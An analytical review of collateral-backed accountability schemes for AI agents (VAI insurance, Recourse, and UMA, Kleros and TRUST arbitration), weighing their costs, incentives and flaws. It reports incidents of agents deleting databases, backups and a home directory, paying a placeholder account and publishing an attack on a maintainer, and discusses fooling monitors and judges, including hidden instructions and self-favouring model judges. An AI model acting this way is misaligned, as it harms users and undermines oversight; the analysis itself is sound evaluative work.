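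In the earlier version, this kind of missing information caused 15 of the 18 false alarms. Two of those runs also contained a real mistake. In one, the agent sent money to the placeholder "UNKNOWN_IBAN" instead of to an account.

The other three false alarms came from unclear rules. In one ClawsBench task, the agent shared a file the user had named after looking only at the file's title and similar details. One rule required the agent to read a document before sharing it, while another allowed it to share confidential files the task described as safe. Three of the five labellers saw no violation. A more complete record would not help here, because the operator has made two conflicting promises.

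The man who wanted to email his wife would probably not file a claim, but a dishonest user could ask the assistant in the chat to write to an unlisted address, wait for it to comply and then collect 0.1 ETH. He would not risk his bond, because the verifier would find a violation every time. The false-alarm rate in a benchmark is a poor guide to how often this would happen, because that would depend on how many users tried it. An operator could prevent this by making the assistant refuse any recipient that the user has not approved through the harness, but the assistant would be less convenient to use.

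### Incidents that leave too little in the trace

Hua and colleagues also asked whether VAI could have dealt with nine real incidents. For eight of them, they found a promise that might have applied, though usually only if the harness had recorded more than it did. For example, if Replit had classed its database tool as destructive and recorded that permission was missing, the predicate could have flagged the call that deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

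Shell commands are harder to check. In July 2026 an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misread the location of a folder and deleted a user's home directory with a single command. VAI can record such a command and check whether the user approved it, but it cannot determine which files the command will delete. Checking a rule such as "never delete a file without permission" therefore requires either a dedicated tool for deleting files or additional monitoring of the computer.

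The ninth incident did not fit at all. After a software project rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer. The trace could show the text, but no predicate could decide whether the article was defamatory.

### The running costs are small

For a short session with the default settings, publishing the hashes on Base cost about half a cent, not counting the fees to register the promise and open the session. Filing a claim cost another half a cent on average, and the verdict cost 0.2 cents. The verifier took about a third of a second to check a trace of 10,000 records.

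The receipts cause most of the delay. Recording and publishing hashes added about 18 milliseconds to each tool call in Hermes, and the signed checkpoints raised this to about 80 milliseconds. In the office tasks, a tool call took 3.8 seconds on average, including the language model's processing time, so few users would notice the delay.

The team filed 16 claims on Base, acting as the user, and each had the outcome expected from the design. The payout in these tests was a hundred-millionth of an ETH, and filing a claim cost 184 times that amount. The tests show that the software works, but not how operators and users would behave with real money at stake. The paper also does not model the right payout or reserve. For an operator, the main cost would probably be the locked collateral.

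### A fixed payout compared with a liability cap

VAI is partly a response to AI companies' contracts, which cap liability at twelve months of fees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. These limits do not apply to certain third-party intellectual property lawsuits, against which Anthropic promises to defend its customers.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct, among other things, from its liability cap. Under either contract, a business that pays $50 a month could normally recover no more than $600.

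The customer in these contracts is often the operator. A company that builds its email assistant on a model from Anthropic and promises its own users 0.1 ETH per breach would bear most of that risk itself. Ten valid claims would cost it 1 ETH, and it could recover at most a year's fees from the model's developer, even if the model caused every breach.

VAI benefits the user because she knows the amount beforehand and can expect a decision within days. By contrast, Anthropic's terms give the parties 45 days to settle a dispute informally before either can go to arbitration.

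However, the payout may match her loss no better than a cap does, because the contract pays only once per promise per session. If the assistant sent a confidential price list to 500 strangers in one session, she would receive 0.1 ETH, the same as for the single email to Bob. Recourse, the protocol by Bindschaedler and colleagues, instead ties compensation to repairing the damage.

### How an operator can empty its own reserve

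The reserve is useful only if it is still there when a user needs it. An operator that retires a promise must wait 30 days to withdraw its money, but it can get the money out much faster by pretending to be a customer.

1. The operator opens ten sessions and registers payout addresses that it secretly controls.
2. In each session, it has the assistant send an email to someone who isn't on the list.
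3. It files ten claims against itself and promptly sends the verifier the genuine traces.
4. The verifier correctly finds ten violations, and the contract pays out the entire 1 ETH.

The operator also gets its bonds back, so the sham costs it little more than the transaction fees. Neither an honest verifier nor a zero-knowledge proof would stop the sham, because nothing in the traces is false.

VAI partly protects users who file early, because the contract reserves money in the order claims arrive. The operator cannot take the 0.1 ETH already reserved for the user who complained about Bob. But an operator that watches its own logs may well discover a serious breach before its users do. It could then file the ten sham claims first, leaving the real victims in the queue for a deposit that might never be made.

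Hua and colleagues reply that such an operator would damage its reputation. The reserve is visible on the blockchain, so anyone could see the ten violations and the empty account. This should deter a company that hopes to keep selling its assistant for years. It is a weaker deterrent for one that is about to close or can start again under another name, and users most need collateral against these operators.

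The contract could instead set aside 0.1 ETH for each user at the start of a session, so that sham claims could not use it up. An operator with 10,000 open sessions would then have to lock up 1,000 ETH instead of 1.

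## Recourse: paying for damage unless someone disputes the claim

Recourse calculates the payout from the damage that remains after an attempted repair, whereas the insurance design from Hua and colleagues pays a fixed sum. If a claim has strong enough evidence and nobody disputes it within a fixed time, the contract pays without a verdict. Bindschaedler and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business, published the protocol in September 2026 and deployed a prototype on a public test network, where the money has no value.

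Recourse also covers a different kind of failure, where an action the operator allowed goes wrong, such as a database update that deletes too much. The customer has to show that the action caused a type of damage the operator agreed to cover, but doesn't have to show that the agent broke a rule.

### What the operator fixes before the agent acts

The operator writes a separate contract for each kind of action and the data it may touch, for example "update rows in the orders table". The operator makes five choices when designing each contract.

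- The scope has to be narrow enough that software can tell from the record of an action whether the contract covers it.
- The compensator is a program that will try to undo the damage. The contract also states what it needs, such as a recent backup.
- The payout formula charges per lost row, per byte or per minute of downtime, up to a cap.
- The bond is the collateral, which a third party can supply instead of the operator.
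- The evidence rules state who must sign the records and how long they must remain available.

The contract also sets deadlines for claims and disputes. Each of the five sample contracts sets the bond at ten times the cap. For instance, the contract for overwriting a code repository's history has a cap of $500 and a bond of $5,000.

Before each action, the operator's software checks that the action is in scope, that the compensator can run and that the bond can cover another maximum payout. If any check fails, the action is ineligible. In a test of 3,500 requests with many deliberate faults, the software admitted only 13%.

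### One deletion, from the command to the payout

The paper's main example concerns Postgres, a widely used database program. The contract pays for lost rows and downtime, with a cap of $1,000 and a bond of $10,000. In an illustrative claim, the rates are $3 per lost row and $5 per minute of downtime, and the agent has to delete 50 test orders from a shop's database.

1. The operator's software admits the action. The orders table is in scope, the last snapshot is half an hour old, and at least $1,000 of the bond is free.
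2. The agent's command is too broad and deletes 5,050 orders. The adapter, the software that passes commands to the database, produces an effect receipt. This identifies the contract, the job and the table, and includes a timestamp and hashes of the instruction and of the data before and after. The adapter signs the receipt, and for stronger evidence the company hosting the database signs it too.
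3. Once someone detects the mistake, the compensator restores the table from the snapshot.
4. The compensator produces a recovery receipt, which states what it restored, when, and what damage remains. Here, 120 orders placed after the snapshot are missing, and the shop was offline for 40 minutes.
5. The formula gives 120 × $3 + 40 × $5 = $560. The customer submits hashes of both receipts, claims $560 and puts down a claim bond.
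6. Other parties can now dispute the claim by putting down a bond of their own. If nobody does so before the challenge window closes, the contract pays the $560 and returns the claim bond.

The agent can keep working during the challenge window as long as the $10,000 covers the open claims and the next action's maximum payout. If the snapshot had been unusable and all 5,000 genuine orders had been lost, the formula would have given more than $15,000, but the contract would still have paid no more than $1,000.

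### Why the repair comes first

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The cloud provider at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but it did so within days, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported. With an immediate payout for the whole database, the operator would have paid for records that the customer got back.

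Repairing first also makes the claim easier to check. Right after a deletion, the customer can only estimate the eventual loss, but after the repair, the recovery receipt contains measurements that can be used in the payout formula.

However, a compensator that relied on the deleted backups in the PocketOS case would have had nothing to restore. If a compensator produces no valid receipt by the deadline, Recourse freezes the bond and either applies a default rule or sends the claim to arbitration. A deadline short enough to help an offline company might well expire before a cloud provider recovers the data by hand.

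### Four levels of evidence

Recourse sorts evidence into four levels according to who vouches for it.

| Level | Who vouches for the evidence | How Recourse treats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Anyone can replay the action from public data | Pays unless someone disputes it |
| L1 | The provider, such as the database host, signs the receipt | Pays unless someone disputes it |
| L2 | The operator's adapter or compensator signs the receipt | Sends it to arbitration |
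| L3 | The claimant describes what happened | Applies the contract's default rule |

The distinction between L1 and L2 matters most because at L2 the operator holds the adapter's signing key and could sign a false receipt. An L2 receipt therefore isn't enough for a payout without arbitration. At L1, both sides have to trust the provider rather than the operator. L0 doesn't require this trust, but a private database would have to publish evidence of its state in a public log before it could qualify.

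The team tried the adapters with Postgres, the version-control program Git and a local imitation of an Amazon cloud service. The software rejected 19 of the 60 test actions as out of scope. Repairs roughly halved the damage from the rest. In Git, for example, it fell from 3,223 units to 1,398.

The team ran all three systems on one machine it controlled, so every receipt reached only L2. Under the protocol's rules, all of these claims would have gone to arbitration. For a receipt to reach L1, a real provider would have to sign something like its audit log, and the current adapters don't support this. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but it has not yet produced the evidence needed for the fast route.

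### Which claims need an arbitrator

Besides the ineligible actions, which Recourse turns away beforehand, a claim can take three routes.

The optimistic route is for claims with L0 or L1 evidence and a payout that a program can calculate. UMA, a service that accepts claims unless someone disputes them, handles the challenge window.

Claims go to arbitration if evidence is missing or somebody has to interpret it. In the $560 example, this would happen if the host's signature were absent, the snapshot were older than the contract allows, or the receipt did not clearly identify the table. A formula based on "reasonable compensation" would also send the claim to arbitration. The arbitrator would be Kleros, which has paid jurors decide disputes. The prototype used a stand-in because Kleros does not run on the test network.

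Recourse does not cover losses above the cap or knock-on losses outside the contract. For example, if the missing orders led a warehouse to send goods to the wrong people, the shop could not recover the cost of the returns.

The team tested these rules on ten kinds of case, and the software chose the expected route every time. Since the team wrote the software, the rules and the expected answers, this mainly shows that the software follows its specification. Two people who first sorted the cases by hand disagreed about two of them, a partly failed repair and a loss above the cap. That disagreement is more informative than the test result, and both kinds of case could easily be common in real claims.

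### Half the simulated losses, and where the saving came from

The evidence that Recourse reduces losses comes from a simulation. The team generated a stream of database commands, injected faults and counted each deleted row as one unit of harm. The team then compared Recourse with simplified versions of other arrangements. One imitates *Atomix* (2026), a system that groups the effects of an agent's tool calls so that software can complete or undo them together.

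The table gives the results with a simulated human approval rate of 60%.

| Arrangement | Harm done | Repaired | Paid for | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Local repair, as in *Atomix* | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Centralised escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

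Recourse left 2,530 fewer units of harm uncompensated than local repair did. Payouts account for 1,198 of these, and the other 1,332 come from actions that Recourse did not execute. Repairs recovered 1,796 units with or without those actions, so the compensator probably could not have undone the harm that Recourse avoided.

An operator could get this part of the benefit by refusing risky actions, without a blockchain or collateral. The simulation doesn't count the value of the refused work. For the actions that ran, payouts covered about a third of the harm left after repair.

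The reduction varies with the random faults. At an approval rate of 70%, uncompensated harm fell by 42.0%, from 6,057 units to 3,511, in a single-seed comparison. Across ten seeds, the average reduction was 49.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 12.6 percentage points. The team calculated the interval from 50 results, five for each seed. If the five repetitions were identical, as the paper's word "deterministic" suggests, only ten results were independent and the interval should be well over twice as wide.

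### Why use a blockchain if escrow does as well?

In the simulation, centralised escrow, where an ordinary company holds the deposit and makes the payouts, had exactly the same losses as Recourse. Both had the same payout formula, bond and faults, and the simulated company always paid what it owed, so the simulation could not show any advantage of the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that escrow is also simpler.

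They argue for a blockchain because an operator could otherwise refuse complaints, keep the money after losing a dispute, or close and take its records with it. They also call a smart contract neutral, since neither the operator nor the customer can release or block the money alone.

These advantages follow from the design, and the team did not measure their value. An independent escrow company could also hold the money neutrally and pay out over the operator's objections, if both sides trusted it. The paper is inconsistent about whether centralised escrow keeps lasting records. It says in one place that escrow offers no lasting history, but elsewhere that outsiders can reconstruct the history.

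Even with the blockchain, the operator also controls much of the system. In the prototype, a single operator runs the software that admits actions, the adapter, the compensator and the store of evidence. The contract would stop this operator from keeping the $560 after losing a dispute, but not from losing the receipts the customer needs to make the claim. Recourse protects the customer most when an independent provider signs the receipts and the customer keeps copies.

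### When disputing a claim pays

On the optimistic route, a false claim succeeds unless somebody objects. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate when a monitor would find this worthwhile. Let b be the claimant's bond, γb the disputer's bond, c the cost of inspecting the claim, and p the chance that the dispute succeeds. The disputer gains b if it wins and loses γb if it doesn't, so its expected profit is

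p × b − (1 − p) × γb − c.

The disputer breaks even when p × b × (1 + γ) = γb + c. Dividing both sides by b × (1 + γ) gives the threshold

p* = (γ + c/b) / (1 + γ).

With equal bonds of $100 (so γ = 1) and an inspection cost of $10, p* is 1.1 / 2 = 0.55, so the monitor should dispute only if it has at least a 55% chance of winning. If the disputer's bond were $50, the threshold would fall to 0.40, but obstructing honest claims would also become cheaper. The claimant's bond must not be too small either, because if both bonds were $10, a monitor that was certain to win would only break even.

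The formula is too optimistic for the prototype, because a successful disputer on UMA receives only half of the claimant's bond. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* explains the reason. If the disputer received everything, a dishonest claimant who was about to be caught could quickly dispute its own claim from another account and get the whole bond back. With half the reward, the threshold becomes

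p* = (1 + c/b) / 1.5,

or 0.73 in the example. Even with free inspection, it would be two-thirds. UMA also requires the two bonds to be equal, so an operator that uses it cannot lower the threshold by reducing γ.

A monitor also normally has to pay for an inspection before it knows whether the claim is false. If inspections are always right and the monitor disputes only the false claims it finds, then with a $100 bond on UMA it earns $50 for each false claim and spends $10 on every claim it checks. At least one claim in five must be false for the monitor to cover its costs.

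False claims may be much rarer than that. About 1.5% of all UMA proposals lead to a dispute, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). UMA is mostly used for purposes other than damage claims, including prediction markets, where people bet on future events. If 1.5% of damage claims were false, the average reward would be 75 cents per inspection. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) discusses the general problem, known as the verifier's dilemma. If there are never any errors, checking earns nothing, so nobody has a financial reason to do it.

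A larger bond would help, but the customer has to post it. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that UMA typically requires a $750 bond, which is more than the $560 the shop is claiming. Even with a $750 bond, the average reward at a 1.5% rate would be only about $5.60 per inspection.

The operator, or whoever supplied the collateral, has a much stronger reason to check claims than a stranger hoping for a reward, and is therefore a more plausible monitor. If it defeats a false claim for $560, it keeps the $560 and wins half the claimant's bond. With $100 bonds on UMA, its threshold for disputing is 110 / 710, or about 0.15, so it would also profit from disputing many claims that are probably valid.

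### What happens when nobody looks

In a simulation of the optimistic route, claimants exaggerated their losses and nobody disputed the claims. The loss rose from 3,782 units to 18,853, about five times as much. This is a worst case, since it assumes that even the operator doesn't dispute claims on its own bond.

A false claim could still go undisputed. UMA's default challenge window is two hours, so an operator might sleep through it. A company that has closed may have nobody left to object, and an operator secretly behind the claim would not want to. UMA recommends longer windows for insurance, where payouts are large and rare and a day's delay does little harm. A Recourse contract can and probably should set a longer window.

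Recourse does not pay monitors for watching, and according to the paper, small or unusual claims will remain exposed until someone does. Paid monitoring already exists for optimistic rollups, networks that process transactions away from Ethereum and rely on others to report false results. *Proof of Diligence* (Rana, Bala and Tyagi, 2024) describes a network of ten paid operators on three continents that watches two rollups. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests for monitors and penalties for those that do not respond correctly and on time.

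These methods would be harder to apply to damage claims. A rollup publishes its transaction data, so an outsider can recalculate the result. An outsider with access to the shop's receipts could check the signatures and arithmetic but could not count the orders in the shop's private database.

When someone disputed the exaggerated claims in the simulation, the protocol rejected them. The loss still rose to 5,272 units, presumably because a rejected claim pays nothing, even for the part of the damage that was real. When monitors colluded, with collusion set to succeed half the time, the rate of wrongful rejections reached 58% and the loss rose to 4,676 units.

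This collusion test leaves out the risk that an attacker could borrow voting tokens to swing the result. UMA sends disputes to its Data Verification Mechanism, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes as a vote by token holders. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that borrowed tokens could not directly swing the result because UMA settles disputes against fixed bonds, but the bonds only open the dispute.

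### How much collateral is enough

For a single claim, the bond doesn't need to exceed the payout cap. In the simulation, 6,260 units went uncompensated with a bond of half the cap, and 4,760 with a bond equal to the cap. Larger bonds made no difference because the cap limited the payout.

The extra money matters when several actions fail at once. A bond of ten times the cap fully covered bursts of up to eight failures, but a burst of 16 left a shortfall of 2,983 units. Agents that all run on the same faulty model could easily cause such a burst.

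The operator could rule out a shortfall by reserving the full cap for every action until the deadline for claims on that action passes. If customers had a week to file claims, a $10,000 bond would cover only ten database updates a week. To allow more updates, the operator would have to lock up more money, buy outside cover or accept that some customers may receive only part of what the contract promised.

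### What a claim costs

The paper's cost figures need correcting. Ethereum and networks built on it charge for computation in units called gas. The full sequence for an undisputed claim uses about 1.85 million units. The team measured a price of 0.011 gwei per unit on the test network (one gwei is a billionth of an ETH) and assumed an exchange rate of $3,000 per ETH:

1,854,097 × 0.011 × 10⁻⁹ × $3,000 ≈ $0.06.

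This is about six cents, although the paper describes it as less than one cent. For the main Base network, the paper gives a cost of $278, which is 28% of the $1,000 cap and would make small claims pointless. That figure assumes a gas price of 50 gwei. According to Base's documentation, the minimum is 0.005 gwei and the price normally stays at or near it, so the paper's assumed price is about 10,000 times too high for ordinary conditions. At the minimum price, the computation would cost about three cents. Base also charges a fee, typically larger than the computation cost, for publishing the transaction data on Ethereum.

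Both of the paper's figures also include registering the contract, which accounts for nearly a third of the gas but happens only once. They leave out arbitration fees and the cost of locking up money. An operator that could earn 5% a year elsewhere would give up $500 a year by posting a $10,000 bond. At six cents per claim, that equals the computation cost of more than 8,000 claims.

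## Violations that need judgement: token votes, juries and auditors

Suppose a shop's sales agent tells a customer that a printer comes "with a two-year guarantee". A linked page explains that the guarantee covers parts but not labour, and the customer later pays $150 for a repair. The agent's operator has promised that the agent will not mislead customers, and has backed this promise with locked collateral. Signed records can prove what the agent wrote and which terms applied, but not whether the sentence was misleading, and reasonable people would probably disagree about that.

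Recourse sends claims that need judgement to arbitration, and the predicates in Hua and colleagues' insurance design cannot decide them. UMA would have its token holders vote, Kleros would draw a jury, and a proposed network called TRUST would divide the record among auditors. All three reward people for agreeing with the majority because they have no known correct answer to check judgements against.

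### A token vote at UMA

The customer would publish a claim, such as "the agent misled me about the guarantee", through the same process Recourse uses for damage claims. An operator with money at stake would almost certainly dispute it, so UMA's token holders would decide.

Voters lock up tokens, and a voter with more tokens has more votes. Votes stay secret until voting closes, so later voters can't copy earlier ones. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side lose a small part of the tokens they locked up. A voter who read the evidence correctly is therefore still penalised if the others outvote them.

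The voters would also need to see the conversation, so the customer would have to make it public. A careful vote earns the same reward as a lucky guess, so a voter has little reason to spend an hour judging a case about a $150 repair.

### The Ukraine minerals market

A dispute in March 2025 shows how such a vote can go wrong even when far more people are watching. Users of Polymarket, a prediction market that uses UMA, had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), the implied chance of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the market paid out on "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed to the deal. Ukraine and the United States signed a minerals deal on 30 April.

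Many users blamed a single large holder. Cointelegraph quoted a researcher who said the holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified one account with about 1.3 million tokens that voted "yes". Both figures may describe the same person, since the smaller one covers only one account.

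Even 25% is not a majority, so at least a third of the remaining votes must also have gone to "yes" for it to reach half. A user quoted by Cointelegraph instead said that the large holders who vote in every dispute had ignored a clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and feared the penalty for dissent. Nobody seems to have made much money from the result, which fits this explanation somewhat better than a planned theft. Theft is still possible, because an attacker could have bet from accounts that nobody linked to the votes.

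Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon, but it stood by UMA's vote and refused refunds, according to the CoinDesk reporter Malwa (2025). It denied that this was a "market failure" and promised clearer rules. In August 2025, UMA's voters approved a change so that only approved accounts can propose outcomes for Polymarket. This should reduce careless proposals, but anyone can still dispute a proposal, and large token holders vote as before.

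A dispute about a printer guarantee lacks the public answer and the thousands of interested observers that the question about Ukraine had. Nobody would buy millions of tokens to win $150, but someone who already owns them could change the verdict at little extra cost. An operator facing thousands of similar claims might well find it worth paying that person to do so.

### A jury at Kleros

In Kleros, a few randomly chosen people decide each dispute, rather than everyone who holds its token. Kleros works with ERC-792, a standard that separates the contract holding the money from the arbitrator that rules on disputes. An operator can therefore name Kleros as the arbitrator in advance without building a court into its own contract. A companion standard, ERC-1497, covers how parties submit evidence.

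1. The customer requests arbitration and pays the fee. Both sides submit evidence.
2. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token. Someone with 10% of the stake in a court can expect about 10% of the seats.
3. The jurors vote. Those in the majority share the fees and some of the stake of those they outvoted.
4. The losing side can appeal by paying for a larger jury, with twice as many jurors plus one.
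5. The contract follows the final ruling, and the winner recovers the fee from the loser's deposit.

Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on the last rule to discourage frivolous disputes in Recourse, though they say they have not verified it independently.

Suppose each juror costs $20, so a jury of three costs $60. A customer claiming $150 gains on average if 150p exceeds 60(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so the claim is worth bringing only if p is above about 29%. An appeal to seven jurors would cost $140, and a second appeal to fifteen would cost $300, twice the amount in dispute. Most small claims would probably end with the first jury.

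This matters because appeals are the main protection against an unlucky draw of jurors. The table gives the chance of each outcome if jurors vote independently. The attacker's column assumes that every other juror votes correctly.

| Jurors | An attacker with 30% of the stake controls the verdict | The verdict is right if each juror is right 60% of the time | The verdict is right if each juror is right 40% of the time |
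|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 13% | 71% | 29% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% | 21% |

Larger juries protect well against an attacker with a minority of the stake, but they improve the verdict only if the average juror is more often right than wrong. People who stake crypto tokens may be more likely than most people to think that customers should read the terms. If so, an appeal to a larger jury would add more people with that view, and the customer would be more likely to lose.

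### TRUST: auditors who each see a piece

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors that checks how an AI system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. In the paper's example, two models calculate the same correct stroke-risk score for a patient, so a check of the score alone would pass both. But one of them skipped an age rule and inferred high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading it in the notes.

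The network splits the record into segments. Programs check calculations, language models check ordinary reasoning steps, and human experts check the hard ones. To protect trade secrets, each auditor sees only their own segment and the context immediately before it.

That is a poor fit for the printer dispute. The guarantee did last two years, and the linked terms were accurate. The combination of a reassuring sentence and silence about labour costs may have misled the customer. Auditors who each saw only one segment could pass them all, and Huang and colleagues concede that errors spanning several segments may go undetected.

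A segment passes if auditors with about two-thirds of the committee's stake approve it. A larger stake raises both an auditor's chance of selection and the weight of their vote. If one auditor holds 40% of a committee's stake and four others hold 15% each, the largest can fail a segment alone. The threshold also puts the burden on the agent, because with equal stakes a segment fails even if three of five auditors find that the agent did nothing wrong.

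TRUST's slashing penalises the auditors, so an operator that wanted to back a promise with collateral would have to connect the verdict to a separate contract.

### How TRUST scores an auditor

Each human auditor has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which changes after every segment:

r(t+1) = (1 − γ) × r(t) + γ × 1[vote correct].

The last term is γ if the vote was correct and zero otherwise, and γ is 0.1 by default. "Correct" means that the vote agreed with the consensus. An auditor who disagreed may lose a penalty P, with probability

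p_slash(r) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) × (1 − r).

The paper's example uses a reward of 6 units, a penalty of 8 and a p_max of 0.5. The initial p_min of 0.2 breaks the paper's condition for making dishonest auditors lose money, so the example raises it to 0.35.

Take an auditor whose reputation is 0.80.

- On the first segment, she votes with the majority. She earns 6 units, and her reputation rises to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82.
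- On the second, the others outvote her. Her chance of a penalty is 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.377, so she expects to lose about 3 units. Her reputation falls to 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738.

If they outvote her again, her chance of a penalty will be 38.9%. With a p_min of 0.35, a good reputation gives little protection, because an auditor with a perfect record still has a 35% chance of a penalty, compared with 50% for one with the worst possible record.

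The scheme can also pay people who don't read anything. In an earlier paper on the system, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, put the share of segments that are actually correct at 70–85%. If the consensus is usually right, an auditor who approves everything will agree with it about that often. Even at the lowest reputation, this auditor earns

0.70 × 6 − 0.30 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units

per segment on average, exactly what the paper calculates for an honest human who errs 30% of the time. At 85%, the average rises to 4.5 units, so approving everything would pay better than honest work. The proposed remedy is to plant segments with known errors and look for auditors whose approval rate never changes with difficulty. It is a sensible idea, and it gives the network a partial answer key, but the published profit calculations don't include it.

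### What the TRUST experiments measured

The main test, from the 2025 paper, used 200 reasoning records with labelled steps. TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. The team then flipped some of the auditors' votes to simulate corruption. With 20% flipped, TRUST scored 63.4% and the majority vote 61.4%. TRUST's lead over the majority vote therefore shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 2, although the paper says it widens as corruption increases. Flipping a fixed share of votes is also a poor simulation of a coordinated attack, since conspirators would concentrate their false votes on the cases that matter to them.

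In another test, 15 doctoral students checked solutions to ten school-level maths problems alongside programs and language models. TRUST reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.40 when the software cut the solutions into arbitrary chunks instead of logical steps, so the result depends heavily on how well the software divides them. Ten problems are also too few to establish much.

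The 2026 paper also reports that pre-approval by the network cut harmful actions by AI agents from 8.2% to 0.4% on two benchmarks. This is the result closest to policy enforcement, but the paper doesn't give the number of tasks or explain how the team identified harmful actions. The average delay was 340 milliseconds, but the paper also says an audit by programs and language models takes 7.5 seconds, so either the network examined only a small share of the actions or the test used a faster check. The paper's sample approval contract counts the approver addresses that a caller supplies but doesn't check that any of those approvers approved.

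The claimed protection against hostile auditors needs correcting too. The abstract promises correct results with up to 30% adversarial participation. In a worked example with 10%, five humans check a segment, honest ones err 30% of the time, and at least four must vote correctly. The paper puts the chance of success at 84.7%. But each seat votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the paper's formula gives

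5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

With 30% hostile auditors, the chance falls to about 18%. Enlarging the panel would eventually lower it further, because on average only 63% of votes would be correct, which is below the 66% threshold. The network would need better human auditors or a lower threshold.

### Why agreement might stand for truth

The usual defence of majority-based rewards draws on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in New York without talking beforehand will tend to choose a famous place, since each expects the other to think of it. Jurors are supposed to converge on an honest reading of the evidence in the same way. They all have the same transcript, and a juror who expects the others to read it honestly does best by doing the same.

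This works well enough when the evidence is clear. However, the reward depends on the truth only through what each juror expects the others to say. Suppose a juror earns $6 for voting with the majority and loses $3 on average for voting against it. She thinks the sales agent misled the customer, but sees a 60% chance that most jurors will disagree. If she votes honestly, she expects

0.4 × $6 − 0.6 × $3 = $0.60.

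If she votes against her own view, she expects $2.40. When every juror reasons this way, the verdict reflects what jurors think the other jurors will consider normal.

This hurts careful jurors most. A juror who notices that the shop changed the linked terms after the sale has better evidence than the other jurors, but may lose money for voting on it. Appeals help if the customer can afford them and the next jury reads more carefully. Planted cases also help, but someone has to know the right answers in advance. For a rule such as "do not mislead the customer", that person's judgement would replace the majority's.

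### Buying a verdict without paying for it

A bribe can exploit the same rewards. Suppose the operator promises $9.10 to every juror who votes "not misled" and ends up in the minority. The table shows what one juror then receives.

| The juror's vote | Most others vote "misled" | Most others vote "not misled" |
|---|---|---|
| "Misled" | $6 | −$3 |
| "Not misled", without the promise | −$3 | $6 |
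| "Not misled", with the promise | $6.10 | $6 |

With the promise, a juror earns more by voting "not misled", whatever the others do. If all the jurors follow their financial interest, they all vote that way, so nobody ends up in the minority and the operator pays nothing. Economists and blockchain developers call this the p + ε attack, where ε is the extra ten cents.

Secret ballots don't prevent bribery, because jurors eventually reveal their votes and a smart contract can make the payments automatically. The briber needs enough money to make the promise credible, but for three jurors that is only $27.30. An appeal to fifteen jurors would raise the amount to $136.50, still less than the cost of the repair.

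Better replies include a counter-offer from the customer, although an operator can usually afford a larger one. Jurors could also arrange for a narrow majority to vote honestly while the rest collect the bribe, which would make the attack expensive, but they would need to trust each other. People who hold a court's tokens also lose money if it becomes known for selling verdicts. This probably deters large holders from corrupting a famous case, but it is weak protection in a small dispute that nobody else is following. The table also leaves out the fact that some jurors will vote honestly because they think they should.

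### Language models as judges

Language models could read every transcript for a few cents, which would remove one reason for lazy verdicts. TRUST assumes that they are wrong about 5% of the time on standard reasoning tasks. In the 2025 test, however, the best model was wrong on almost a third of the records and the worst on almost half. If five models with a 5% error rate voted independently, at least four would be right 98% of the time. At the best model's measured error rate, this would fall to 48%.

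Those models had 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. They were also tested on checking reasoning in subjects such as maths and science, which differs from judging whether a customer was misled.

An operator might also choose a judge from the same model family as its agent, and that judge might favour the agent's work. The 2025 paper compared how often two models approved their own reasoning and each other's. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B approved its own reasoning 44.4 percentage points more often than the other model's, while a small DeepSeek model approved its own 11.3 points less often. Huang and colleagues treat the gaps as bias, but GPT-OSS-20B is the larger model and may have reasoned better, so both judges may have been partly right to prefer its work. TRUST hides the source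 of each segment and showed no such bias, but it judged only 34.1% of the records in this test correctly, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B alone.

A panel of models helps less if its members tend to make the same mistakes. The 2026 paper's calculations assume independent errors, though it recommends choosing models from different families. It also cites studies in which models favoured longer answers, and warns that hidden instructions can manipulate an automated auditor. Both problems matter here because the agent under investigation wrote much of the evidence. An operator could try to sway the judge by having its agent attach long, reassuring explanations to every sale, even if they did little to inform the customer.

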